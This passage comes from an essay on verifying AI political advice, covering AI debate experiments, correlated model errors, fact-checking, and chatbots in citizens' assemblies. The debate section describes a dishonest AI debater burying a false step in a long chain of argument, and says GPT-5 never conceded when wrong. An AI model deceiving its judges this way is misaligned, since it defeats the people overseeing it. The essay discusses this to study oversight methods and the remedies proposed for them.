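*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to politics. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two AI advisers on opposite sides or to a single adviser. Debate made them 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate, depending on the topic. This is encouraging because the judges already had opinions on these subjects. But on COVID-19, debate helped sceptics, who most needed it, by only about 5 points, compared with about 15 for people with mainstream views. Every claim also had an answer that the researchers could look up.

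Comparing debate with a single adviser also somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because in experiments of this kind the single adviser often has to defend a wrong answer. A voter whose ordinary chatbot is usually right would gain less from adding an opponent, and could end up worse off if the opponent talked her out of something true.

### When both sides are wrong, or the judge is lost

Debate cannot expose a mistake that both systems make. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two of the chatbots in the Dutch municipal test could have argued at length about which national party suited a voter without either mentioning a local one. Using models from different companies reduces this problem but does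 not eliminate it, since all five chatbots in the Dutch test came from different companies.

The method also fails if the judge cannot follow the step that decides the matter. Suppose the second AI says that the San Francisco study is unreliable because its address histories are incomplete, and the first replies that the economists corrected for this. The debate now depends on whether the correction worked. The voter can't judge that any better than she could before, so she may choose the side that sounds more confident. She also cannot expect the AI that is wrong to admit it, since GPT-5 never conceded when it was wrong in the puzzle experiments.

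A dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. Barnes and Christiano described the tactic in 2020, after trials in which people debated physics problems. The dishonest side breaks its argument into a long series of plausible steps, one of which is false. The honest side knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot say which step is false. It can object that one of the steps must be wrong, but anyone could say the same about a sound argument.

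Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other must estimate how likely each is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the argument does not depend on very small differences in those estimates. Their result is mathematical, so it does not show whether voters could judge such a debate.

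Somebody also has to choose the two answers to debate. In a debate over whether the cap would reduce the housing supply, the side that says yes might win fairly without the voter ever hearing that the law in San Francisco kept tenants in their homes. If the question is what a city owes future renters, the judge can pick a winner, but her choice shows only which argument she preferred.

### Fact-checkers and their machines

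Professional fact-checkers mostly examine factual claims that politicians and other prominent people make in public. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. But correcting a claim does not necessarily undo its persuasive effect. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan and colleagues (2019) corrected claims by Donald Trump, and his supporters' beliefs became more accurate while their opinion of him stayed much the same. Similarly, a voter who learns that the 15% figure was misleading may still oppose the cap.

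Fact-checkers often choose different claims, so they do not always check each other's work. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared two American fact-checkers and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. Their ratings of those statements agreed only moderately, and most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale, between true and false. A later comparison of PolitiFact and Snopes by Lee and colleagues (2023) found only one conflict among 749 matching claims, after allowing for differences in their rating scales. Readers can therefore probably rely on a verdict that a claim is plainly false, but they have less reason to rely on the choice of what to check, which can favour one side even if every verdict is right.

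The International Fact-Checking Network uses outside assessors to check whether its members disclose their funding, explain their methods and correct their mistakes. Voters then have to trust the assessors, but this is still an improvement, because fact-checkers publish their sources and a rival newspaper or a politician who objects can check them.

Only the user sees most of what a chatbot writes, so its false claims are harder to fact-check than a senator's, which reach everyone in the same words. A chatbot may phrase a similar claim differently for each of a thousand voters without a fact-checker reading any of them, and only another machine could check that many versions.

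Suppose an automated checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 16% of the claims in our voter's 37-claim conversation are false, the checker will flag about eight claims, five of them false and three true. She could look into those eight in 40 minutes, compared with three hours for the whole conversation. But more than a third of the flags would be mistakes, so she should not treat a flag as proof that a claim is false.

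In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed people news headlines along with ChatGPT's judgement of them. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, yet people became no better overall at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure.

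In the more cautious *Science* study, researchers compared a sample of their automated ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. A newspaper or regulator could check a popular chatbot the same way and publish the sample. Citizens would have to trust the fact-checkers, and neither the fact-checkers nor the automated ratings would cover what the chatbot left out.

### An expert on call at a citizens' assembly

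In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot, give them several weekends to study a question, and ask them for recommendations. The members usually have to agree on a text, whereas a deliberative poll only measures its members' opinions. Assembly members hear from experts on different sides, but they do much of their work in small groups, and experts cannot join every group.

A chatbot could do the checking if it answered only from material that people on both sides had approved. Voting aids already work this way. Michel Schimpf's team built Wahl.Chat for Germany's 2025 election. It answered from party manifestos and said so when a manifesto did not cover a question. It attributed each claim to a party instead of presenting it as fact. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a determined user could still push it into biased answers. In the Netherlands, Naomi Kamoen of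 Tilburg University helped develop a stricter chatbot, which explains difficult terms using only answers that researchers have written. This prevents it from inventing studies but also limits it to questions the researchers expected.

This kind of help may most benefit members with the least education, who might otherwise stay quiet. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, found that participants without a degree were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot alongside a voting aid and to feel better informed afterwards, though false claims can also make people feel informed.

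Some proposals would use AI to improve people's reasoning without offering them a conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2020) describes a system that asks users what they mean, points out contradictions and supplies missing facts, then leaves the decision to them. But questions can also steer people. A group discussing housing may reach a different conclusion if its assistant keeps asking about future renters than if it keeps asking about evictions. Organisers could test for this by giving groups different sets of questions and comparing their conclusions.

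AI can also help an assembly draft its statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that writes a joint statement from members' written opinions and revises it after they criticize it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Members can check such a statement against their own views, which is much easier than checking a claim about rents. But they have to trust the system not to leave out a minority's point that they never saw.

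### Should everyone else follow the assembly?

Suppose 100 citizens study the rent cap for four weekends and vote 70 to 30 against it. Our voter, who was not among them, might reason that people like her, with more time and better information, have done her checking for her.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She calls following a decision *blind deference* when a person had no part in it, has no control over it and isn't convinced of the reasons for it. The assembly's members resembled the public when the organisers drew their names, but they have since changed their minds while the public has not. The voter also doesn't know whether she would have sided with the 70. If she shares the values of the other 30, following the majority would mean voting against her own considered view. Lafont wants assemblies to influence public debate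 rather than replace it, for instance by showing that informed citizens reject a policy most people take for granted.

Alfred Moore's *Critical Elitism* (2017) offers a reply, at least where the assembly or its experts make factual claims. Moore accepts that citizens cannot examine most expert claims, but thinks they can avoid deferring blindly as long as the claims stay open to public challenge. Citizens then rely partly on other people who are able and willing to object, and they have a reason to accept a claim if none of those people does.

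How good a reason depends on whether critics would have spoken up. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 20% chance that the assembly's housing forecast contains a serious error. If landlords, tenants' groups and economists have all read it, and would have exposed such an error 80% of the time, their silence should lower her estimate to about 5%. If hardly anyone has read it and the chance of exposure was only 5%, her estimate should stay at about 19%. (Both figures assume that nobody would have discredited a sound forecast.)

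Moore's condition is hard to meet when an AI adviser talks to one person at a time. The tenants' group never sees what a chatbot told our voter about San Francisco, so she can't conclude anything from the lack of objections. An assembly could do better by publishing every question its members asked the AI, with the answers and the documents behind them, early enough for outsiders to object before the final vote.

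Lafont's objection remains strong for the part of the decision about values. Even if landlords and tenants examine a forecast and find no fault with it, that doesn't settle how much future renters should matter to the voter. If she supports the cap, the 70 to 30 vote gives her good reason to read what persuaded the majority and what the 30 said in reply.
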